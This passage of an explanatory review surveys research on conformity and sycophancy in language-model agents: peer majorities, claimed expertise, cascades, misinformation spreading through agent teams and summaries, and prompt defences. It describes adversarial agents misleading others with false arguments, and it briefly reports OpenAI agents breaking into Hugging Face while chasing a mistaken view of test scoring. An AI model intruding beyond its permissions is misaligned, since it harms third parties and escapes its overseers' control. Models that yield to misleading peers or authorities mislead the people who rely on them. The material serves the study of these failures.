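
All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked a few questions many times each and observed how the spread of answers changed.

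The researchers used ten sentences with a missing word, including one in which environmental groups protest but "the ______ destruction of the rainforest" continues. Each model filled each blank 100 times, and GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless" for the rainforest sentence. The researchers then collected other words that the model had written at least 5% of the time. They also had another model generate words that the first model had never written, which were close to its most frequent choice in meaning, moderately distant or far from it.

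Next, the model chose from two of these words and two fillers, first alone and then after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. The table shows how much more often models chose that word when ten participants had picked it.

| Word paired with the model's favourite | Increase with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model had written | 49 points |
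| Unwritten, near in meaning | 30 points |
| Unwritten, medium | 24 points |
| Unwritten, far | 0 points |

All six models shifted toward alternative words they had written themselves, by 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and by 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With a single participant, the average shift was 22 points. The shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then hardly changed. No model moved noticeably toward a word with a very different meaning, however many participants had chosen it. Some of Asch's subjects, by contrast, followed the majority even when its error was very large.

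A calculation can account for this pattern. Suppose peers' agreement multiplies by ten the odds that a model chooses their answer. If the model would have chosen that answer 30% of the time on its own, the odds go from 3:7 to 30:7, and the probability rises to 81%. If it would have chosen the answer once in a thousand times, the odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, and the probability rises only to about 1%. The same influence therefore changes an uncertain agent's answer much more often than a confident one's. This would also explain why models conform more in subjects they know less about.

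Rajasekaran and Vasileiou connect the words a model had already written with informational influence and the unwritten words with normative influence. They use these terms as labels and do not claim that models feel pressure. The calculation needs only one kind of influence for both. They also suggest, but did not test, that someone could lead a model to a distant answer through a series of small, plausible steps. Several words fit each of their blanks, so most of the shifts were from one suitable word to another and were not errors.

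### What the peers say

In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, peers who said they were absolutely certain persuaded models less often than peers who gave plain answers. The difference was 4.2 points on MMLU, 6.6 on GPQA and 12.7 on SimpleQA, and it appeared in at least 21 of the 23 models on each set. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat claims of certainty as suspicious, but they tested only one wording, so the effect could be specific to it. Hao and colleagues found that a peer's assertion that its answer was correct made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

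Adding a one-line reason to a peer's answer had a small and uneven effect. It raised average conformity by 2.1 points on MMLU, 0.1 on GPQA and 3.2 on SimpleQA, but only 14, 12 and 16 of the 23 models, respectively, conformed more. The reason, that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", could accompany any answer to any question. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that models respond more to the content a peer offers than to the peer's conviction. Their result supports the claim about conviction better than the claim about content, because the reason they added contained no information about the question.

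In experiments by Ko and colleagues, adversarial agents wrote real arguments, and the quality of those arguments affected how often a representative agent answered correctly. A representative running on Qwen2.5-7B got 29.9% of MMLU-Pro questions right against three adversaries running on the same model, but 22.6% when the adversaries ran on the more capable Qwen2.5-14B. A Qwen2.5-14B representative got 37.4% right against Qwen2.5-7B adversaries and 31.3% against adversaries running on its own model.

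Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the prompt did not show the representative which model had written each message. A simpler explanation is that more capable models write more convincing false arguments. Capability can't explain every result, though, because on MMLU-Pro GPT-4o misled both Qwen representatives less than Qwen2.5-14B did, despite generally being the stronger model. An argument may be more convincing when it resembles what the representative would have written.

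Longer arguments lowered scores even with a single adversary. When the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, a Qwen2.5-7B representative lost three to four points on BBQ. Qwen2.5-14B lost about ten points on scenes that contained the answer and almost nothing on scenes that did not. A longer argument can also make more claims, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of additional claims.

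Ko and colleagues also told adversaries to stress their credentials, their logic or the reader's emotions. None of these styles made three adversaries more effective against Qwen2.5-7B. Against Qwen2.5-14B, appeals to credentials and logic lowered accuracy in every MMLU-Pro category. All three styles lowered the model's accuracy by up to seven points on BBQ scenes that left out the answer, but had no effect on scenes that contained it.

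### Claimed expertise

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tests how credentials affect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a person at the expense of accuracy. The experiment keeps a wrong answer fixed and changes only the credentials of the person said to have given it. It uses questions from the US medical licensing exam and three models of eight or nine billion parameters. After each question comes a line such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." In other versions, the person is a chief resident, a third-year medical student or a first-year medical student.

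The more senior the person, the more often the models adopted the wrong answer. The first-year student had almost no effect. With the physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. The size of these drops is uncertain because Joswin and colleagues say the models had answered the questions correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but report a baseline of roughly 60%. This does not affect the ranking of the four people.

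They also trained a classifier to read the correct option letter from a model's internal activity on questions without a hint. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. On questions where the physician had changed the model's answer, its accuracy in the later layers fell to about 5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erases the correct answer.

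This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A score that far below chance shows that the internal activity now points to the hinted letter, but the model may still have the medical knowledge behind its original answer. One of the paper's examples suggests that it does. Asked about the urine of a diabetic patient who had missed three days of insulin, Gemma-2-9B worked out the same correct values with and without the physician's hint, but with the hint it chose an option that contradicted them.

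*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reached a different conclusion about expertise. Models agreed with a user's wrong opinion regardless of the expertise the user claimed, and "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe". Joswin and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment stated the opinion before the question, whereas theirs stated it afterwards. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end made all five models yield more, by up to 9.9 percentage points. However, it is not obvious why order would make a model sensitive to rank. It could also matter whether users describe themselves or the prompt describes someone else.

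The same five models yielded more to several agreeing authorities than to one, so the effects of numbers and credentials can add up. Hu and Qu's results also suggest that expertise has some effect, since a panel of professors led models to abandon more correct answers than unnamed people did. Labels that don't mention expertise can also matter, as Soffer and colleagues showed with colour groups.

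### Peers with a history

Agents that work together for some time can also see how their peers answered earlier questions. Weng and colleagues built a test called BenchForm to measure what this does. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions on reasoning and language, which the agent under study answers under five protocols:

- **Raw:** The agent answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** Six scripted peers give the right answer first.
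- **Wrong Guidance:** The six peers give the same wrong answer first.
- **Trust:** The peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer to the last one.
- **Doubt:** The peers answer the earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer to the last one.

Nobody tells the agent whether the earlier answers were right. For the largest model of each series, the table shows the share of answers that were correct under Raw but wrong under each of the three misleading protocols.

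| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

A record of correct answers made the wrong answer more persuasive to four of the five models, though only slightly to Qwen2-72B. A longer record had a larger effect. Llama3-70B's error rate in the Trust condition rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five.

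Weng and colleagues call all of these figures conformity rates. But the peers in the Doubt protocol give the right answer at the end, so an agent that answers wrongly has moved away from them. The high Doubt rates show that peers with a bad record can make an agent abandon a correct answer it would have given alone.

Llama3-70B gave up far fewer correct answers when one of the six peers disagreed with the others. For Qwen2-72B, however, one dissenting peer raised the error rate in the Trust condition from about 30% to 39.9%.

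Larger models did better in BenchForm. The share of correct answers that Qwen2 kept under both Trust and Doubt rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version to 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version. This seems to conflict with Hussain and Nielbo, who found no effect of size. The likely explanation is that a larger model in the same series usually stores more knowledge, while models from different developers differ so much in training that size is a poor guide to how much knowledge they store.

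The models' own explanations did little to establish why they had changed their answers. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 changed answers. Llama3-70B acknowledged the influence of the other agents in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in seven of 260. But Qwen2-72B had changed its answer in all 260 cases, so its explanations are poor evidence of the cause.

### Majorities when no answer is right

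In the studies described so far, the peers' answers could be better or worse than the agent's own. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) removed this difference in quality to measure the attraction of a majority by itself. Science Advances published the study in August 2026, as ScienceAlert reported.

In one experiment, each agent in a group started with one of two arbitrary opinions, assigned at random. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it the current opinions of all the others and prompted it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier choices, no reward for agreeing and no reason to prefer either option.

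The researchers described the state of a group by *m*, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the size of the group. If 60% hold the first opinion, *m* is 0.2. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the formula

P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the "majority force". At β = 0, agents choose at random whatever the others think. With a 60% majority, an agent picks the majority's opinion about 60% of the time at β = 1 and about 77% of the time at β = 3. In terms of odds, the agent starts from even odds and the group multiplies them by e^(2β*m*), much as agreement multiplied the odds by ten in the earlier example.

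A small majority tends to grow only when β is above 1. Below that, agents choose the majority's opinion at a lower rate than its current share of the group, so any lead tends to shrink. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β must also exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Physicists use the same equation to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

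For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limits how large a group can get and still agree. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group they tried. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula and sometimes went against small majorities. The models were no worse at counting opinions in longer lists, so miscounting does not explain the decline in β.

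The more capable models followed the majority more, which is the opposite of what Hussain and Nielbo found. But the same model could follow the majority when both options are equally good and resist it when it knows the right answer, because only then does it have a reason to resist. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so its limits on group size do not apply to current systems. Its values of β do not measure how often an agent would give up a correct answer, and are more relevant to choices that are arbitrary or that agents treat as arbitrary. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that a norm could spread among agents through conformity alone, and that undoing the conditions that produced it might not reverse it.

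## How a false claim spreads through a group

A wrong majority begins with one agent's error, often an unintentional one. The agent might read an outdated web page or misremember a date, then pass the false claim on to the group.

### From a blog post to a premise

Suppose five agents are preparing a report on a factory that opened in 2014. Agent A finds a blog post with the wrong year and writes in the shared notes, "According to a local blog, the factory opened in 2011." Agent B summarises the notes and shortens this to "The factory opened in 2011." Agent C copies the year into a timeline. Agent D subtracts 2011 from 2026 to get the factory's age and recommends the inspection due after 15 years. Agent E checks the draft and finds the same year in the notes, the summary and the timeline.

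B's summary left out the only sign that the year came from a blog, so an agent that reads only the summary has no particular reason to doubt it. D's recommendation doesn't mention 2011, so it will stay in the report even if someone later corrects the year in the notes and the timeline.

Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, measured how false claims spread through simulated teams of agents doing software and data work. In 226 tasks, they gave one agent a false statement, and a separate model judged whether each later response from the other agents endorsed the statement or relied on it. Of these responses, 17.7% did so with GPT 4.1 mini, 20.7% with Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B and 40.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. In a separate test on Llama, more plausible falsehoods spread further. Not all of this spread is conformity, because an agent in such a team often has no source except the other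 agents' messages, and its job is to use them.

Results from the same benchmark suggest where a claim might lose its source. Mazumder and colleagues planted an identifier that agents should have passed on unchanged, and recorded how far it travelled. With GPT 4.1 mini, it travelled nearly the whole route when agents could reach one another directly, but on average only half the route in networks where several agents' work flowed into one. Across the four models tested, the identifier disappeared 1.6 to 5 times as often per step in those networks as in a simple chain. Like the identifier, a phrase such as "according to a local blog" is a detail found in only one input, so it may well disappear at the same points, though the benchmark did not test this.

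Staff of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents shared a mistaken belief about how the test would score them and organised much of their joint work around it. The case does not establish that conformity was the cause, because the agents based the belief on a published paper about the test, which several of them could have misread separately.

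### Five repetitions of one source

Agent E saw the year 2011 in three places, but all three came from one blog post, which made them weaker evidence than three independent sources. Suppose a question has two possible answers, which E initially considers equally likely, and each source is right 70% of the time. One source that supports an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3, which makes it 70% likely. Five independent sources that agree multiply the odds by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, which makes the answer 98.6% likely.

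If five agents repeat one source that is right 70% of the time, their answer is still only 70% likely to be right. The last four agents would have written the same thing whether the source was right or wrong, so their messages add no evidence.

E usually can't tell these two situations apart, because in both its prompt contains five messages with the same answer. It could count sources instead of messages if each message were labelled with its source. A designer could also have a program remove repeated claims or screen the shared memory before agents read it. Neither step would make copies of one model independent.

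### When agents answer in turn

A group can also waste independent evidence that its members have. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. In their model, called an information cascade, people decide one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not why.

Suppose agents take turns answering a question with two options. Each agent sees all the earlier answers and receives a private hint that points to the right option 70% of the time, independently of the other hints. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent follows its own hint.

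The first agent can only follow its own hint. The second also follows its own hint, whether that hint agrees with the first answer or creates a tie. If the first two answers match, the third agent knows of two hints for that option and has at most one against it, so it gives the same answer whatever its own hint was. The fourth agent can work out that the third answer reveals nothing about the third agent's hint, so it faces the same choice as the third. From then on, every agent repeats the answer and the group learns nothing from their hints.

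The first two agents are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining cases their answers cancel out, and the next two agents are in the position of the first two. When a cascade starts, it is therefore wrong with probability

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%.

If nine agents with the same hints voted separately, the majority would be wrong about 9.9% of the time. With 25 agents, that error rate would fall below 2%, but the risk of a wrong cascade would stay at about 15.5% no matter how many agents joined.

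Each agent in the cascade makes a reasonable choice given what it knows. Even when the third agent's hint points the other way, the first two agents' option is still 70% likely to be right. But because the third agent follows them, later agents never learn what its hint was. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a ninth agent treated eight matching answers as eight separate hints, it would put the odds at nearly 900 to 1, but the two hints behind those answers justify only 49 to 9.

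Language-model agents don't calculate like this. De Marzo and colleagues found that they follow majorities even when there is no evidence to infer. The model applies most directly to agents that speak in turn. It applies less directly to multi-agent debate, because the program already has the agents' separate first answers and can count them.

### Debates with a misinformed agent

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, compared debate with separate voting in groups where no agent tried to deceive. They had a model write misleading passages for 1,142 questions on common sense, moral judgement and general knowledge. A false passage about the question cut a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant or empty text usually made little difference.

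In one experiment, three agents debated for up to five turns after none, one, two or all of them had been given a misleading passage. For comparison, the same model answered three separate times, with the passage included in the same number of runs, and the majority answer was used. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the separate vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models tested. Two agents that haven't seen the passage can outvote one that has, but in a debate the misinformed agent can first persuade one of them.

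When two or three agents had read the passage, debate was often more accurate than the separate vote, by up to 24 points when the group decided by voting. Llama-3.3-70B benefited on only some of the tasks. Even after debate, groups in which every agent had read the passage were 16 to 45 points less accurate than one agent that hadn't.

The misinformed agent had many more chances than an uninformed agent to change a peer's answer, because it disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. It was not especially persuasive, though. In a disagreement, an uninformed agent was no more likely to adopt the misinformed agent's answer than an uninformed peer's. That comparison is somewhat uneven, because an uninformed agent in a disagreement was usually right.

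Speaking order also mattered, with other agents adopting the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in at most 17% when it spoke first. Some designs take the last speaker's answer as the group's decision, which gives a misinformed last speaker even more influence.

Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer, and these did more harm than the average passage. The rates therefore apply to effective misinformation rather than to every error an agent might read.

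### Correct answers lost in live debate

Agents can mislead one another even when they are given no false passage. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates in which three agents exchanged their reasoning. Each agent used GPT-4o-mini or one of two weaker models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The questions came from MMLU, CommonsenseQA (a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table shows how often the majority was right before and after debate in six of the ten groups.

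| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
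| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA in all ten groups and on MMLU in seven, but raised it on GSM8K in six. Each figure comes from five runs of 100 questions, with standard errors of up to about four points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

In almost every group, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A fairly accurate group has more right answers to lose, so this doesn't prove that wrong arguments are more persuasive. Wynn and colleagues suspect that training has made the models too agreeable. However, in Hao and colleagues' experiment, asking agents to reconsider without any peers was enough to change many answers, and Wynn and colleagues did not test for this.

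In one of their transcripts, GPT-4o-mini builds on a false premise. It was asked how much more likely a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. It correctly subtracted 25% from 50% and answered 25. After reading the other agents' solutions, it put the chance of a second even number at 2/6 instead of 3/6 and changed its answer to 33.33. The arithmetic was correct given that premise, so an agent that checked only the arithmetic would have accepted the new answer.

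### Who can read whom

In a larger group, agents may see only some of the others. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, and varied the number of neighbours each agent could read from two to six. In each round, an agent gave a verdict, its confidence and a short reason. A formula then combined its verdict with those of its neighbours:

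*s* = [α*p*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + (1 − α) Σ *p*ⱼ*y*ⱼ] / [α*p*ᵢ + (1 − α) Σ *p*ⱼ].

Here *y* is 1 for a verdict of "false" and 0 for "true", *p* is the confidence in that verdict, and α is the weight on the agent's own verdict. The subscript *i* stands for the agent, and the sums run over its neighbours *j*. The program recorded "false" if *s* was at least 0.5.

For example, an agent with α = 0.75 might be 90% confident that a claim is true while all its neighbours are 80% confident that it is false. With two neighbours, *s* is 0.37 and the agent keeps its verdict, but with six, *s* is 0.64 and the program changes it. The formula adds the neighbours' confidence instead of averaging it, so an agent's verdict changes more easily in a denser network.

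Working alone, GPT-4o judged 70% of the claims correctly. In groups with α = 0.75, accuracy was 79% with two neighbours and 85% with six, and the average time to agreement fell from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. The extra connections apparently helped because most verdicts were initially right. When the majority was wrong, denser groups were more likely to settle on the error with high confidence. Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below nine points, so the gain from 79% to 85% may not be reliable.

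The formula makes this a weak test of the agents' own behaviour. Han and colleagues also ran groups without the formula, in which agents changed their verdicts only in response to what they read. In these groups, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71% with two neighbours to 76% with six, and the agents again agreed sooner when they had more neighbours.

In another arrangement, six agents reported to a central agent that made the decision. A GPT-4o central agent agreed with 87% of the verdicts from other GPT-4o agents and 74% of those from GPT-3.5 agents. Han and colleagues see this gap as a bias towards the central agent's own model, but it may come from shared knowledge and mistakes, because copies of a model would often agree even if they never read each other's work.

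### How many endorsements a claim needs

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how many peers must accept a claim before an agent does. They told Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", and asked it to adopt or decline the claim. The adoption threshold is the number of accepting peers at which the model is equally likely to adopt or decline.

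For a plausible temperature, the threshold was 3 peers if they were professional meteorologists and 9.4 if they were people known for spreading rumours. The threshold was also higher for less plausible claims. For Mistral-7B, it was 2.1 peers for a claimed temperature of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

These numbers depend heavily on the prompt, which told the agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. An agent described instead as highly sceptical and independent never accepted the claim, while one described as very trusting accepted it when just one peer did. The order of the thresholds is therefore more informative than their exact values.

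When agents need several endorsements before they believe a claim, its spread depends on where the first believers are. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents in networks with an average of six neighbours each and started with 12% of them as believers. A borderline forecast reached an average of 67% of the agents in a ring, where an agent's neighbours are mostly linked to one another, and 43% in a network with random links. A few believers close together in a ring can give the next agent several endorsements at once, while random links scatter those endorsements among different agents. Chance also mattered a good deal, since for some claims, identical settings led to widespread belief in one run and very little in another.

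They then tested whether agents would drop a belief. They told an agent that it currently believed the claim, told it how many of its peers still did, and asked whether it would maintain or abandon the belief. In each group, they gradually turned up to 40% of the agents into permanent believers, then removed them. The claim spread as the number of permanent believers rose, and belief stayed at 100% even after they had all been removed.

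Banerjee and Moghaddas report the area between the curves for rising and falling pressure, which was 0.067 for the 22°C claim and 0.252 for the implausible 45°C claim. They don't give a retention threshold in numbers of peers. The area was larger for the 45°C claim because it needed more permanent believers to take hold, whereas belief in either claim persisted without them.

The paper concludes that a false consensus is much easier to maintain than to establish. But in the test, once everyone believed the claim, each agent learned that all its peers still did, and nobody offered evidence against it. This shows that agreement can sustain itself without outside support, but not that it would survive a correction. In the cascade model, a consensus rests on only two hints, and publishing two contrary hints would be enough to end it. The experiment did not test whether agents would respond as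 readily to contrary evidence.

### False claims in memory

An agent that works for a long time can't keep every conversation in its prompt, so many systems store summaries instead. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false claim survives being summarised. They compare the result to the Mandela effect, a false memory shared by many people and named after the mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

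In the experiment, 13 models answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone. Each model then read a conversation in which several agents agreed on a wrong answer and offered misleading evidence for it. In one condition, the model answered again immediately. In another, the program condensed the conversation into a short summary and gave the model only that summary in a new conversation before it answered again. The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong for seven of the models.

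| Model | Immediately after the conversation | From the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

The rate fell in 12 of the 13 models, but in most of them more than half of the effect remained. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to memory decay, although the program gave the summary straight back to the model. It seems more likely that the rate fell because the summary left out persuasive detail. Llama3.1-8B's rate rose, perhaps because its summaries presented the group's conclusion as a fact, without the conversation it came from. The agents also argued for their answer, so these figures reflect both conformity and persuasion.

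Xu and colleagues also gave the agents separate roles, such as an expert who endorses the false answer and a doubter who comes to accept it. On the immediate test, this group misled nine of the 13 models more than the ordinary group did. The results from summaries in this condition are unreliable. GPT-5's reported error rate was 39.3%, but its other reported figures imply that it was wrong on at most 19% of the questions.

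### Warnings about unreliable information

Becker and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, with a clear gain in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Each task had fewer than 200 questions, so a small drop in accuracy could have gone undetected.

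Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. By then, the other agents had already stated their answers.

Xu and colleagues told agents to start from their own knowledge and to justify any departure from it. With this instruction, GPT-4o lost 17.8% of its correct answers immediately after the ordinary group's conversation, down from 46.0%. They also trained Llama3.1-8B on examples of resisting false claims. It then gave up far fewer correct answers to misleading groups, but when its peers gave the right answer, it abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone. Adding examples of accepting good guidance lowered that figure to 1.1% and kept most of the resistance.

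## Legitimate updates and the cost of blocking them

Peers cannot mislead an agent that never changes its answer, but they cannot correct it either. The value of a defence therefore depends on how often peers are right when they disagree with the agent and how many of their corrections the defence blocks.

### When an agent should yield

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and an agent is 70% confident that the answer is yes. Four peers all answer no, and each is right 60% of the time.

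The agent starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favour of yes. A peer that is right 60% of the time answers no with probability 0.6 if no is correct and 0.4 if yes is correct. Each independent peer therefore multiplies the odds of yes by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. After four of them, the odds are

7/3 × (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.46,

which makes yes about 32% likely. The agent should switch, even though it is a better judge than any one of its peers.

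If all four peers copied one source that is right 60% of the time, they count as a single peer. The odds of yes fall only to 7/3 × 2/3 ≈ 1.56, a probability of about 61%, so the agent should keep its answer with somewhat less confidence.

An agent usually can't tell whether its peers answered independently or copied their answers. If they answered independently, switching would be right 68% of the time and refusing 32%. If they copied, switching would be right 39% of the time and refusing 61%.

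The right choice also depends on the agent's own confidence. An agent that started at 90% would still be 64% confident after four independent peers disagreed, and should keep its answer. Agreement among peers is much stronger evidence when there are four options and wrong peers spread evenly over the three incorrect ones, because independent mistakes then rarely coincide. This does not apply to peers that share misconceptions, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

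The calculation assumes that the 70% and 60% figures are accurate, but a working agent seldom has such figures for itself or its peers. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and count how often agents yield when they should and when they shouldn't.

### Resistance, receptivity and over-blocking

Hussain and Nielbo use two rates. Let *a* be the agent's answer alone, *b* its answer after it has seen its peers' answers, and *t* the correct answer. Then

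resistance = P(*b* = *t*, given that *a* = *t* and the peers agree on a wrong answer),

receptivity = P(*b* = *t*, given that *a* ≠ *t* and the peers agree on *t*).

A defence over-blocks if it makes the agent reject correct claims as well as false ones. The natural measure is the receptivity it costs:

over-blocking = receptivity without the defence − receptivity with it.

If receptivity falls from 60% to 45%, for example, the defence over-blocks by 15 percentage points, and the agent misses a quarter of the corrections it would otherwise have accepted.

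An experiment in which peers are always wrong cannot detect whether a defence also blocks correct updates. Soffer and colleagues cut average conformity from 13.3% to 6.9% by telling models that the peers belonged to a different model family. That label would count as a good defence if resistance were the only measure, but it carries no information about the answer, and models may well also discount outsiders who are right. Soffer and colleagues tested only wrong majorities, so we don't know how often this would happen.

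The 23 models in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment had the following average rates when they faced four unanimous peers without any defence.

| Question set | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% | 94.3% |

On question sets where the models were less accurate on their own, they followed their peers more, whether the peers were right or wrong. This is partly sensible. On SimpleQA the models were right only 9.4% of the time on their own, so there was little reason to prefer their own answers.

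The sum of the two rates indicates how selectively an agent yields. If an agent kept right and wrong answers equally often, the sum would be about 100%, though not exactly, because agents sometimes switch to a third answer. The actual sums are about 135% on MMLU, 111% on GPQA and 112% on SimpleQA. So even without a defence, the models were more likely to keep an answer if it was right, but only slightly more likely on the two harder sets, GPQA and SimpleQA.

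### Four prompts and one line

Hussain and Nielbo then added instructions to the same scripted exchange. Four of the methods they tested rely on wording alone:

- Question Distillation is an instruction to focus on the question and the facts, and to ignore how the other assistants framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona describes the agent as a confident, independent expert who relies on its own knowledge and doesn't defer to others just because they agree.
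- Reflection is a request to reconsider the question carefully on its own merits before answering.
- Anchored Reconsideration is an instruction to decide on the merits, and to change an answer only for a specific reason why the others are right and the agent is wrong.

Question Distillation comes from *Conformity in Large Language Models*, and Weng and colleagues proposed Empowered Persona and Reflection. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration themselves, hoping it would raise both resistance and receptivity. The table shows how much each prompt changed the two rates, in percentage points.

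| Prompt | MMLU: resistance, receptivity | GPQA: resistance, receptivity | SimpleQA: resistance, receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Distillation | +5.1, −5.8 | +3.9, −5.4 | +1.8, −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5, −9.5 | +8.0, −10.8 | +5.4, −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9, −15.3 | +8.3, −16.0 | +10.0, −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9, −10.7 | +4.6, −11.2 | +5.1, −5.6 |

Every prompt increased resistance and reduced receptivity on every set. Only Question Distillation's two changes on SimpleQA were small enough to be due to chance.

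Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity for these four prompts, for the models without any prompt, and for Devil's Advocate, a method that adds a dissenting peer. On each question set, the six results lie close to a downward-sloping line, which they call the resistance–receptivity frontier. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in resistance on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. On MMLU, each additional point of resistance goes with a loss of about two points of receptivity. The slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other sets, so the pattern is not an artefact of averaging.

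A simple model explains why the points should fall along one line. Suppose an agent abandons its answer whenever its peers' influence is stronger than its own support for that answer. Its right answers tend to have more support than its wrong ones, but the levels of support overlap a lot. A prompt that weakens the peers' influence therefore makes the agent keep some right answers and some wrong ones that it would otherwise have abandoned, and a stronger prompt makes it keep more of both. To improve both rates, the agent needs more evidence about which side is right. Reasoning through the question before answering can provide that evidence, and it was the only method that raised both rates, though only in subjects where the models could work out the answer.

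The same trade-off appeared before Hussain and Nielbo added any prompt. On MMLU, the more accurate models conformed less to wrong peers, but they also had lower receptivity, meaning they were harder to correct on the questions they got wrong (the correlation between accuracy and receptivity was −0.42).

Six data points are not many, though, and the trade-off varied between prompts. For each point of resistance gained on MMLU, receptivity fell by 1.1 points with Question Distillation, 1.9 with Reflection and 2.2 with Anchored Reconsideration. Anchored Reconsideration resembles the warning that Hao and colleagues tested, which also prevented more beneficial changes than harmful ones.

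### When Reflection pays

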